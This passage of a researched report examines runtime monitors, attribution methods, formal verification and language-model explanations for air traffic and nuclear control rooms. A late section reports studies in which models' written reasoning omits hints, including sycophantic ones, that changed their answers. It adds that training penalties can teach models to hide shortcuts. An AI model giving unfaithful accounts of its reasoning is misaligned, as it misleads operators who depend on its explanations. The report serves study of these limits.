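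Christensen and colleagues use the same ranking argument to set the threshold of their design domain. With 99 familiar records held back and a limit of 5% on false rejections, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. In 20 repetitions on artificial data, between 4.9% and 5.2% of familiar inputs fell below a threshold set this way. The guarantee limits only false rejections, not how many unfamiliar inputs get through. The researchers did not test the method on data that had shifted since development.

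### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

The most useful aviation figures come from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, in which Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added three monitors to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the specified approach. The second rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, pixel variety or number of edges. The third compared the network's internal features with those of correct detections.

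The researchers kept only the 64% of available training images that lay within the specified approach. They then tested the monitors on 2,212 artificial images of runways that the network had not seen. The first two columns of figures are shares of all the images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs among those accepted |
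|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors removed nearly half of the wrong outputs, but rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed about two fifths of the wrong outputs. If an operator saw only the accepted outputs, more than one in six would still be wrong. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

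The image monitor did much better on deliberately damaged images, which it is meant to detect. With the heaviest added noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images and the monitor rejected all of them. The feature monitor caught only a small share of these errors, equal to 4.7% of all the images. With light noise, however, the image monitor rejected nearly every image, although the network still got about two thirds of them right.

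These results show that unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error, since a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. The link can still be strong enough to be useful. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) reports on a network that imitates a slower simulation of nuclear accidents. Across 1,100 test scenarios, its error tended to grow with distance from the training data, so the researchers use that distance to choose which scenarios to run through the full simulation. This works well for an analyst who has time to run the simulation, but a controller with 47 seconds needs a faster fallback.

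A detector with good published results can still give operators mostly false alarms. Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. This rate is about 95% for a useless detector, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains, and zero for a perfect one. Even a 5% rate is a heavy burden when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the detector catches 9 or 10 of them and raises about 500 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are genuine. False alarms also teach operators to disregard alerts, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

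*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tests detectors of disturbances in an industrial process, a task related to recognising unfamiliar input. It sets the false-alarm rate at 0.1% of samples, which a control room could tolerate, though at one sample a second this would still be 3.6 false alarms an hour. On data from a real plant, the neural detectors caught more than 10% of the disturbed samples for only four of nine disturbances, and did worse than classical methods.

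### Why no detector can catch everything

Some unfamiliar inputs have the same values as familiar ones, so any test that accepts the familiar ones must accept them too. For example, an input might be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 in familiar cases and 1 in unfamiliar ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best possible test rejects every value above 1.64 and catches 26% of the unfamiliar inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with that false-alarm rate can catch more, however large a neural network it uses.

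That test also requires knowing in advance that unfamiliar values tend to be high. Without this knowledge, engineers would have to check for unusually low values too. Rejecting everything beyond 1.96 in either direction keeps the false alarm rate at 5% but catches only 17% of unfamiliar values. A detector tuned to one kind of unfamiliar input is usually less sensitive to others, so a good result on known anomalies may not carry over to new ones.

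More information can raise the limit. For example, adding the aircraft type as an input could separate drones from airliners that fly at the same speed. In tests on the real plant, the measured signals provided no such distinguishing information when a manipulation shifted them in a way consistent with the plant's physics. Change-point detection, which looks for sudden changes in a signal's behaviour, did no better than chance in those cases.

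### Slow drift

The traffic, the equipment or the weather can also change over months until the training data no longer represent current operations, even though each new input may still look ordinary. If the mean of one input moves by half a standard deviation, a check that rejects 1% of training values would reject about 2% of new ones, and operators would probably not notice the difference.

The change is much easier to see in a batch. If engineers take one value from each of 100 independent flights, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations and almost impossible to miss. A controller sees only individual cases and may get used to the new traffic as it arrives, so the organisation that runs the system should check for drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data every week or month.

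Some drift leaves the inputs unchanged. If airlines adopt slower climbs, the weights and altitudes will look the same, but the predictions will become wrong. Detecting this requires comparing predictions with outcomes. That is fairly easy in air traffic control, because radar shows a few minutes later how fast the aircraft climbed. It is harder for reactor diagnosis, because real faults are rare.

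Drift can also reveal that the original domain was too narrow. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off model specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. If nobody thought of cargo flights during development, the developer will discover the omission only in service. A monitor might flag each such flight as unfamiliar, and a crew might dismiss each warning as a nuisance. The developer needs to see those warnings together to realise that the specification is wrong, and then decide whether to retrain the model on new data or stop its use on cargo aircraft. Operators can help by reporting advisories they reject, since a rising number of rejections may be the earliest sign of drift, but they can't decide during a shift whether to retrain the model or restrict its use.

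## Why a neural network's output is hard to explain

Input checks can show that a network received valid data similar to its training data, but not that it processed the data appropriately. A network has no written rule to look up, because its output comes from many weights acting together, and a single weight usually has no meaning by itself.

Even in a very small network, no single weight explains the output. Suppose a network measures how far two temperature readings differ. One unit subtracts the second reading from the first and outputs zero if the result is negative. Another unit subtracts the first from the second in the same way, and the last layer adds the two results. For readings of 340 and 300 degrees, the units output 40 and 0, so the network outputs 40. The first unit's weights are 1 and −1, and the second's are −1 and 1. Only the combination of these four weights represents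 disagreement between the sensors. An engineer can work this out by hand for four weights, but a single layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has almost 885,000.

Cima and colleagues point out that going through every computation would explain any output, but with millions of computations this may not be enlightening or even humanly possible. Researchers therefore look for simpler explanations of individual outputs, which have to leave something out.

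### Scoring the inputs

Many of these accounts are attributions, which score each input's contribution to an output. For example, a network might turn a coolant temperature into an alarm score that rises by 5 points per degree, from 0 at 300 degrees to 100 at 320, and stays at 100 above that. At the current temperature of 340 degrees, the score is 100.

Gradient saliency calculates how much a network's output would change if each value in the current input changed very slightly. For a camera image, the software colours each pixel by the size of this effect to produce a saliency map. Suppose a network gives an alarm score of 100 points only because the temperature is 340 degrees, and a slight change in temperature would not alter that score. Gradient saliency then gives the temperature a zero. This is correct as a slope, but an operator would probably take it to mean that temperature doesn't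 matter. A related method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight path to the current input from a baseline, a reference input such as 300 degrees. Here the average slope is 2.5 points per degree, and multiplying it by the difference of 40 degrees gives the temperature the full 100 points.

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates the network near one input. The best-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. Each input's score is its coefficient. LIME doesn't need access to the network's weights, but its result depends on how far the copies spread. The temperature's coefficient is zero if all the copies lie within 5 degrees of 340, but about 0.8 points per degree if they spread evenly from 300 to 380 and count equally.

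LIME can expose faults in a classifier. Cima and colleagues recount how LIME's inventors trained one that mistook a husky for a wolf. LIME highlighted the snow in the background, which the classifier had learned to associate with wolves.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

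where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. In words, the software adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the output changes when input i joins, and averages this over all possible orders. The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with no inputs known. With 20 inputs there are more than a million groups, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the scores from a sample.

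The formula doesn't specify v(S). A network needs a value for every input, so someone has to choose values for the unknown ones.

### Two sensors that always agreed

Two temperature sensors sit in the same coolant pipe. In the training data, their readings always matched and averaged 300 degrees. The network learned to output sensor 1's reading and ignore sensor 2. Both sensors now read 340, so the output is 340, and the scores for the two sensors must add up to the 40 degrees above the baseline of 300.

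*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways to define v(S). The baseline definition replaces an unknown input with its baseline value. If only sensor 2 is known, sensor 1 is set to 300 and the output is 300, so sensor 2 never changes the output. Sensor 1 gets an attribution of 40 and sensor 2 gets 0.

The conditional definition averages the output over the training cases that match the known inputs. In every case where sensor 2 read 340, sensor 1 did too, so knowing sensor 2 alone gives an output of 340. Whichever sensor comes first is credited with the whole 40, and the other with nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each sensor 20.

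The sensors could also start to disagree. The table gives the scores for sensors 1 and 2 in that order.

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Output | Baseline scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 340 | 340 | 40 and 0 | 20 and 20 |
| 340 | 300 | 340 | 40 and 0 | 40 and 0 |
| 300 | 340 | 300 | 0 and 0 | −20 and 20 |

An operator should not judge the health of either sensor from these scores. In the first row, the scores of 20 and 20 suggest that two instruments independently support the output, but the network would have given the same output whatever sensor 2 read. Scores of 40 and 0 correctly show that the network relied on sensor 1, but a reader could mistake the zero for a sign that sensor 2 had failed.

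Suppose that in the second row the true temperature is 300 and sensor 1 is broken. Both definitions give a faithful explanation, because the output of 340 comes from sensor 1's reading of 340. An operator who acts on that explanation will still be responding to a false temperature. The evidence of the fault is the 40-degree gap between the sensors, which an attribution doesn't show.

Both definitions are defensible, but each has a drawback. The baseline definition may require running the network on combinations that never occurred in training, such as 340 and 300, for which nothing constrained its output. The conditional definition avoids this, but gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a mortality model in which body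 mass index scored high, even though it wasn't an input, because it correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. A developer checking whether a network used an airline's code could get a false alarm in the same way.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that replacing unknown inputs with reference values and conditioning on the known ones are equivalent only when the inputs are statistically independent. Safety-critical plants duplicate their sensors, so their inputs are strongly dependent on one another.

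### Saliency maps that ignore the network

The simplest way to test an attribution is to change the network and see whether the attribution changes too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, until nothing the networks had learned remained. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers, and compared the resulting saliency maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

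Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several parts of the network had become random. A pilot who sees a map that neatly outlines a runway therefore can't tell from its appearance whether the network has learned anything about runways.

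*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test also has limits. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Failing the test on one set of images therefore doesn't prove that a method always fails.

The problem persists in newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied the test to a method called SplitLRP. Randomising the last three layers of an image network left the ranking of the pixels almost unchanged (a correlation of about 1.00 with the original), although another measure of similarity fell to around 0.5. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan vehicle routes. Disturbing the highest-scoring stop changed a trained network's decision in about half of all steps, which suggests that the scores identify something important. But in one type of network, this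 happened only 1.7 times as often with trained weights as with random ones, so part of the scores came from the network's design rather than from what it had learned.

Comparisons between saliency maps and human judgement are harder to interpret. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists. A map that differs from a radiologist's judgement may misrepresent what the network used, or it may correctly show that the network used the wrong part of the image. A developer would need to know which, because only the second is a fault in the network.

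### Methods that contradict each other

Different attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output, which suggests that attributions do not simply reveal how a network reached it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four datasets. On a network that classified defendants' risk of reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. On images, the correlation was 0.90 between rankings from LIME and a version of SHAP, but 0.001 between rankings from two gradient methods.

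Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 of them had often encountered disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people said they settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. An operator with less time and no training in these methods would be unlikely to do better.

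Sarpong and Commey trace many of the disagreements to methods that calculate different things. In the alarm example above, the temperature scored zero, 0.8 or 100 depending on the method and its settings, and each figure was correct by its own definition. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, so that readers know the baseline and other assumptions behind the scores. The checklist would help developers and certifiers, but a controller has no time to read about baselines during a conflict.

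Two studies varied the model instead of the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models of different types could make the same predictions but have conflicting SHAP explanations. A software update could therefore change the reasons operators are given without changing any advisory. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared models of similar accuracy and tested whether the importance scores matched how outputs changed with the inputs. LIME and SHAP each failed in about 14% of the cases where the test applied, although both usually identified the most important inputs correctly.

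*XALIGN* (2026), a tool that displays several explanations side by side, treats agreement between explanation methods as a sign that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the relation the model learned is correct.

### What attribution cannot reveal even in principle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, properties that users often regard as strengths. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. When the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a linear method scores each input using only that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

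The theorem concerns what the network would do if one input changed a little. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, these scores alone can't guarantee a better prediction than random guessing. The scores depend on the network's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the current input. Bilodeau and colleagues use this in their proof, where they can alter a model far from the current input to produce any score they like without changing its behaviour near that input.

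In the alarm network, for example, integrated gradients gave the temperature 100 points, yet a change of a few degrees from 340 in either direction wouldn't affect the alarm. Another network's alarm score might rise to 100 at 320 degrees and then fall, passing through zero at 340. Integrated gradients would then give the temperature 0 points, although a change of one degree would alter the output. An operator can't tell from either number whether cooling the reactor slightly would clear the alarm.

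The theorem is about the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and measured how well the scores predicted the effects of small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was near chance.

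They recommend instead changing the input, running the network again and seeing how the output changes. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to test whether a network was sensitive to any of ten inputs. The test produced no false alarms and detected more than 90% of real sensitivities. A small network can do this many runs quickly, but the results cover only what someone thought to test.

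Another limit arises when inputs carry nearly the same information, as duplicate sensors do. The network may rely mainly on sensor 1 after one training run and on sensor 2 after the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking of such inputs can't at once be faithful to each network, stable from one training run to the next, and complete, meaning that it places every input above or below every other. They checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies each logical step.

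One study trained 20 neural networks on the same kind of tumour data, each with different random starting weights, and ranked the 30 inputs by average importance. For 380 of the 435 possible pairs of inputs, the order reversed in more than 10% of comparisons. Repeating the estimate on a single network gave only 47 such pairs, so most of the instability came from the training, not the estimation. These rankings cover many cases and don't explain single outputs, but developers use such rankings to look for faulty patterns that a network has learned.

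Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 networks and reporting ties. This gives a stable estimate of which inputs matter for the task, but a reactor crew can't tell from it which of two sensors the one network in their control room depends on. Caraker and colleagues also consider the instability a known circumstance that developers would have to disclose under Article 13 of the EU AI Act.

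### Reading features inside the network

Other researchers study the network's internal features instead of its inputs. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split a layer's activity into a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used related methods to trace the steps one of the company's language models took to reach particular answers. They reported that the methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

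This is progress because researchers can test such an account by switching a feature on or off and observing the output. But scoring the features raises the earlier difficulties again. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features. The correlation for importance was only 0.26 to 0.28, and SHAP didn't reliably predict whether a feature would push the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear model did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. The approach may help developers find faults before release, but it is far from giving a controller a reason they could use within 47 seconds.

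In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear control rooms, Bye (2026) distinguishes "seeing-into" transparency, which explains the automation itself, from "seeing-through" transparency, which explains its function or use. Bye doesn't expect the first from AI but thinks the second may be achievable. The remaining approaches largely follow this advice by replacing the network with something readable, asking it narrower questions, or limiting the harm it can do.

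### Models that people can read

A short list of rules or a small decision tree needs no separate explanation because people can follow its reasoning directly. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using such models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Cima and colleagues report her view but leave transparent models out of their survey because they assume simpler models could not perform well enough for the applications they consider.

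That assumption is reasonable for their example of finding aircraft in camera images, because no one has a short rule for recognising an aircraft from half a million pixels. It is weaker for the two converging aircraft, because positions, speeds and levels are few and a controller already understands them. Developers could check whether it holds for a given task by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same cases. Some designs fall between the two. Rudin's group built a neural network that compares each input with learned typical examples, which people can inspect, but Cima and colleagues note that the rest of the network remains as opaque as before.

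*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) presents Mallard, a recent attempt to do without a neural network in air traffic control. Mallard is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane on either side, 3.5 miles from the centreline. If two aircraft are approaching head-on, Mallard can move them to opposite lanes 7 miles apart, which leaves at least 5 miles between them even if each strays by a mile.

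Mallard sorts each conflict by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed. It then tries the standard remedies for that type in a fixed order, such as a change of lane, a descent or a climb. Before accepting one, it simulates up to an hour of traffic in the whole sector, including variations in wind, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If the remedy causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that too, up to three remedies deep. If it can't, it goes back and tries the next remedy. If no remedy works, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller.

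A controller can learn which conflict Mallard found, which remedies it tried and why it rejected them. The explanation records the steps Mallard actually took, so there is little doubt that it is faithful. Controllers who went through example scenarios said Mallard's logic broadly matched their own.

The trade-off is a narrower range of use. Mallard depends on the lanes, can't produce a manoeuvre outside its library and may not handle dense groups of aircraft well. It would not produce the advised 15-degree turn, because it assigns lanes instead of headings. Kent and colleagues have tested it on only a few simple scenarios, so its safety record is still unknown. They also state that poor data would lead to poor decisions.

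### Asking "why this and not that?"

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the software advised one action instead of another, such as a right turn instead of a left one. Most of the controllers in the study by Fennedy and colleagues wanted this kind of explanation.

In the running example, the question is why the network prefers a right turn of 15 degrees to a left turn of only 10 degrees. The right turn takes aircraft A behind B with a gap of 6.2 miles, and the left turn would take A ahead of B with a gap of about 6.5 miles. Both turns keep the aircraft at least 5 miles apart, so that can't be the reason for preferring the right turn. A good reason might be that passing ahead works only if A keeps up its speed, but the network might instead have learned to turn this airline's flights to the right, which would be a bad reason. The software could test for this by changing only the airline's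 code and running the network again. If the advice switched to a left turn, the code would have made the difference.

An explanation that says what change in the situation would have switched the advice is short and comes from the network's real behaviour. But there are usually several such changes. The advice might switch if aircraft B were two miles further east, or if it were 30 knots slower, and the designer has to choose which to show. Some changes produce situations that can't occur, for which the network's output means little. An explanation that compares the advice with an alternative can also mislead, because any advice looks good next to an obviously bad turn, so the controller should be able to specify the alternative.

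### Proving properties of small networks

Formal verification proves that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a range, while testing covers only the inputs tried. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original logic is a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks, which take up less than three megabytes in total, to imitate it. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

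In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues verified properties of these networks with a program called Reluplex, which searches for an input that violates a property and either finds one or proves that none exists. Each unit in the network either passes on a positive sum unchanged or outputs zero. Both states are linear, so if the state of every unit were known, ordinary algebra could determine whether such an input exists. But 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a unit into its two states only when necessary.

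A verification program proved that a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found a fault in one network. When the aircraft were far apart vertically, the network was supposed either to continue advising a gentle left turn or to end the alert, but for some inputs it advised something else. Developers can correct such a fault before the network is used in flight.

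A proof of this kind is stronger than any explanation and requires nothing of the pilot, but somebody has to write down the conditions to be proved. This is easy for a rule such as "never advise clear of conflict in this region", but nobody can write an equally exact condition for recognising a runway in a photograph. The effort needed for a proof also grows quickly with network size, and image networks have thousands of times as many units. The proof applies only inside the stated ranges, and it covers the network but not its inputs.

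### Checking the advice instead of the network

Operators may not need to understand the network if something else can reject its bad advice. Bye observes that where conventional systems work in parallel with AI, the safety claim may rest on the conventional systems. One of his examples is a controller trained to regulate the level in a tank. Engineers can limit its inputs and outputs and test it for that one use, and a separate safety system shuts the process down if the controller fails. Bye contrasts the 94% accuracy that AI engineers might quote with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. A network is much more likely to be acceptable if it doesn't have to achieve that failure rate alone.

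For the converging aircraft, the check could be a short program that projects every track in the sector forward and blocks any advised turn that leaves less than 5 miles between aircraft. It uses plain geometry, so engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. It would block an unsafe turn whatever the network based it on, including the airline's code. The network's advice would then be limited to turns that the program had already found safe.

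Checking advice with software works best where unsafe advice is easy to define. A reactor diagnosis is harder to check because no formula gives the right answer, but software can still test what the diagnosis implies. If a steam generator tube is leaking, for example, radiation should rise in the steam line, so a diagnosis of a leak without that sign is suspect. Such checks also can't distinguish good advice from merely acceptable advice. They would pass a turn that sends an aircraft into an overloaded sector. When the program blocks an advisory, the controller has less time to find another solution, so the system needs a fallback.

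The check also needs its own data source. If A's track were frozen, a program using the same feed as the network would approve the turn, while one using a second radar would block it.

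## Explanations written by language models

An attribution shows which inputs counted towards an output, but a reactor crew may also want to know, for example, why the software ruled out a leak. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The crew can type their question into one and read a reply in ordinary words. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) defines explainability as operators being able to ask "arbitrary questions about diagnoses" and receive answers grounded in physical models, sensor data and logic.

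The difficult part of explaining with a language model is grounding the explanation in evidence, because the model can write just as fluently without any. Whether an operator can check the explanation depends mostly on where its reasons come from.

In some systems, a language model produces both the advice and the explanation for it. *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024) describes a system that resolves conflicts between aircraft and gives reasons for its actions, as a controller would. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an operator can ask OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it is safe to increase reactor power, and software adds live readings to the question. Operators of such systems have no separate record of the model's reasoning to compare with its reply.

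In a narrating design, other software does the calculations and the language model puts the results into words. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, built GridMind this way for power grids. Established programs produce all its numbers, and the system verifies them before showing them to the user. In tests on standard grid models, it consistently gave correct results with several language models.

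An assistant that cites its sources searches a library of procedures, gives the language model the most relevant passages, and includes references in its answer so that the operator can read the cited pages.

Suppose the controller asks why aircraft A should turn right. A self-explaining model may write that the turn takes A behind B, whether or not that was why it chose the turn. A narrating model would report the geometry program's finding that the turn leaves a gap of 6.2 miles instead of 1.4. A citing assistant would provide the rule that requires 5 miles, which would help a trainee but wouldn't show whether this turn is a good one.

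### A faulty thermometer at Argonne

In Argonne's system for nuclear plants, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim used GPT-4 to explain the output of PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses faults from physics-based residuals. A "symbolic engine" between the two stores the links between residuals, sensors, components and faults. Nuclear Engineering International's *LLMs and fault diagnosis* describes this engine as the basis of the language model's information about the plant. The engine also selects the model's input, because the version of GPT-4 they used could process only about 12 pages of text at a time.

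They tested the system on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. In the loop, a heat exchanger called an economizer cools the hot sodium flowing to a filter with the cold sodium returning from it. Thermocouples, which are electrical thermometers, measure the temperature at the economizer's inlets and outlets. The facility's operators added 10 °C to the signal from TC 117, a thermocouple at the hot side's outlet.

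PRO-AID first checks the heat balance. Suppose the hot sodium really cools from 300 to 220 degrees while an equal flow of cold sodium warms from 130 to 210. If no heat is lost, each stream changes by 80 degrees. With the false signal, the hot stream seems to cool by only 70, which leaves a residual of 10 degrees. The residual shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be any of the four thermometers or a flow reading.

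To narrow down the fault, PRO-AID repeats the calculation, each time replacing one thermometer's reading with a "virtual sensor", a value calculated from other measurements. About a minute after the operators introduced the fault, five residuals had moved far enough from zero to rule out ordinary noise.

| Residual | Thermometer replaced by a calculated value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | None | Active |
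| R3 | TC 114 | Active |
| R5 | TC 119 | Active |
| R6 | TC 116 | Active |

R4 is not among the active residuals. Dave and colleagues don't list its sensors, but the pattern suggests that it is the version that leaves out TC 117. If so, the disagreement disappears only when the software ignores TC 117. A fault in TC 116 would have left R6 at zero instead, and one in TC 114 would have left R3 at zero. In PRO-AID's stored list, only F6, a sensor fault in TC 117, fits the active set.

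GPT-4 then had to explain this. Its first reply correctly named F6 and listed the five active residuals with the sensors each depends on. It gave R5 and R6 the same name although they use different sensors, which looks like a copying error. When the researchers asked why it had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 replied that they would have activated a different set of residuals. This is true, but a crew would learn more from one sentence about R4. The reply also listed the rejected faults as F1 to F4 and F7 to F9, and a reader couldn't tell whether the system has no F5 or the model left it out.

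The replies about individual sensors are weaker. For these, the symbolic engine calculates statistics and GPT-4 interprets them, so the model does more than put a finished result into words. It described a sudden rise in TC 117's average and concluded that the sensor might be faulty. For TC 119, which was working, it noted readings that were "becoming less consistent over time" and a measure that changed direction after the 11th data point, which was also when TC 117 went wrong. It still concluded that TC 119 was operating normally. The conclusion is right, but some of the evidence would fit a fault about as well. GPT-4 may have been given PRO-AID's diagnosis and simply followed it.

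The published test consists of one artificial fault and a few sample replies. Dave and colleagues report no count of right and wrong replies, no trial with operators and no case in which PRO-AID itself was mistaken. The last would be the most revealing, because the language model would presumably explain a wrong diagnosis just as fluently. In the earlier example of the vessel with an open drain valve, the residuals pointed to a working meter, and a fluent explanation of why that meter had failed would have made the leak harder to find.

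Argonne National Laboratory, which develops PRO-AID, reports that the system now ranks possible faults by probability, stops using any sensor it has diagnosed as failed, and has made successful diagnoses on the sodium loop and several light-water reactors. A second model, which can interpret images, converts the plant's piping diagram into input for PRO-AID. This saves much manual work, but if the second model misread a valve, PRO-AID would have an incorrect model of the plant, and the explanations would repeat the mistake.

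The laboratory also mentions studies with nuclear operators on a full-scale simulator but doesn't state that they used the language model. In an earlier study from 2017, *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room*, two licensed crews tried a support system with built-in fault detection. The team had not yet added a language model, so the crews' feedback can't show whether written explanations help.

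### How often written reasoning omits the cause

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question without and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint changes the model's choice, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, as faithful reasoning would.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. It used 12 openly available models and 498 questions, ranging from undergraduate subjects to graduate-level science. Each model answered every question seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model, and in the rest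 it omitted something that had changed the answer. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged the hint better than its size did.

Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint, falling to 53.9% across all the models for sycophancy hints, which suggest that somebody favours a particular answer. A controller who types "I was thinking of turning A right, what do you suggest?" is giving the model such a hint. If the model agrees, the controller may mistake a reply partly shaped by the hint for an independent second opinion.

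A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. Operators are more likely to see the final answer, since they have little time to read the notes. Young also cites a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so operators shouldn't take detail as a sign that reasoning is faithful.

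These percentages are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from control room work, where the rates could be higher or lower.

If developers penalise a model during training for the shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning, it can learn to take them without mentioning them. Penalising reasons that operators find strange might have the same effect.

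Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to developers, who can read thousands of cases and look for patterns, but an operator has one case and needs its explanation to be right. This is a strong argument for narrating designs, where the reasons exist outside the language model. Software could check that every sensor and number in a reply also appears in PRO-AID's output, which would have caught a wrong label for R6. This check wouldn't catch an accurate reply that leaves out the most important fact.

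### Assistants in control rooms

Most of the assistants now reaching power plants and grid control rooms search documents or summarise data. According to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), developers have offered AI tools to nearly all 94 US reactors this year, and most have accepted. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports the August launch of one such tool, NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. Its developer, Atomic Canyon, began by downloading 53 million pages of public records from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, doesn't expect AI to make operating decisions even in the long term.

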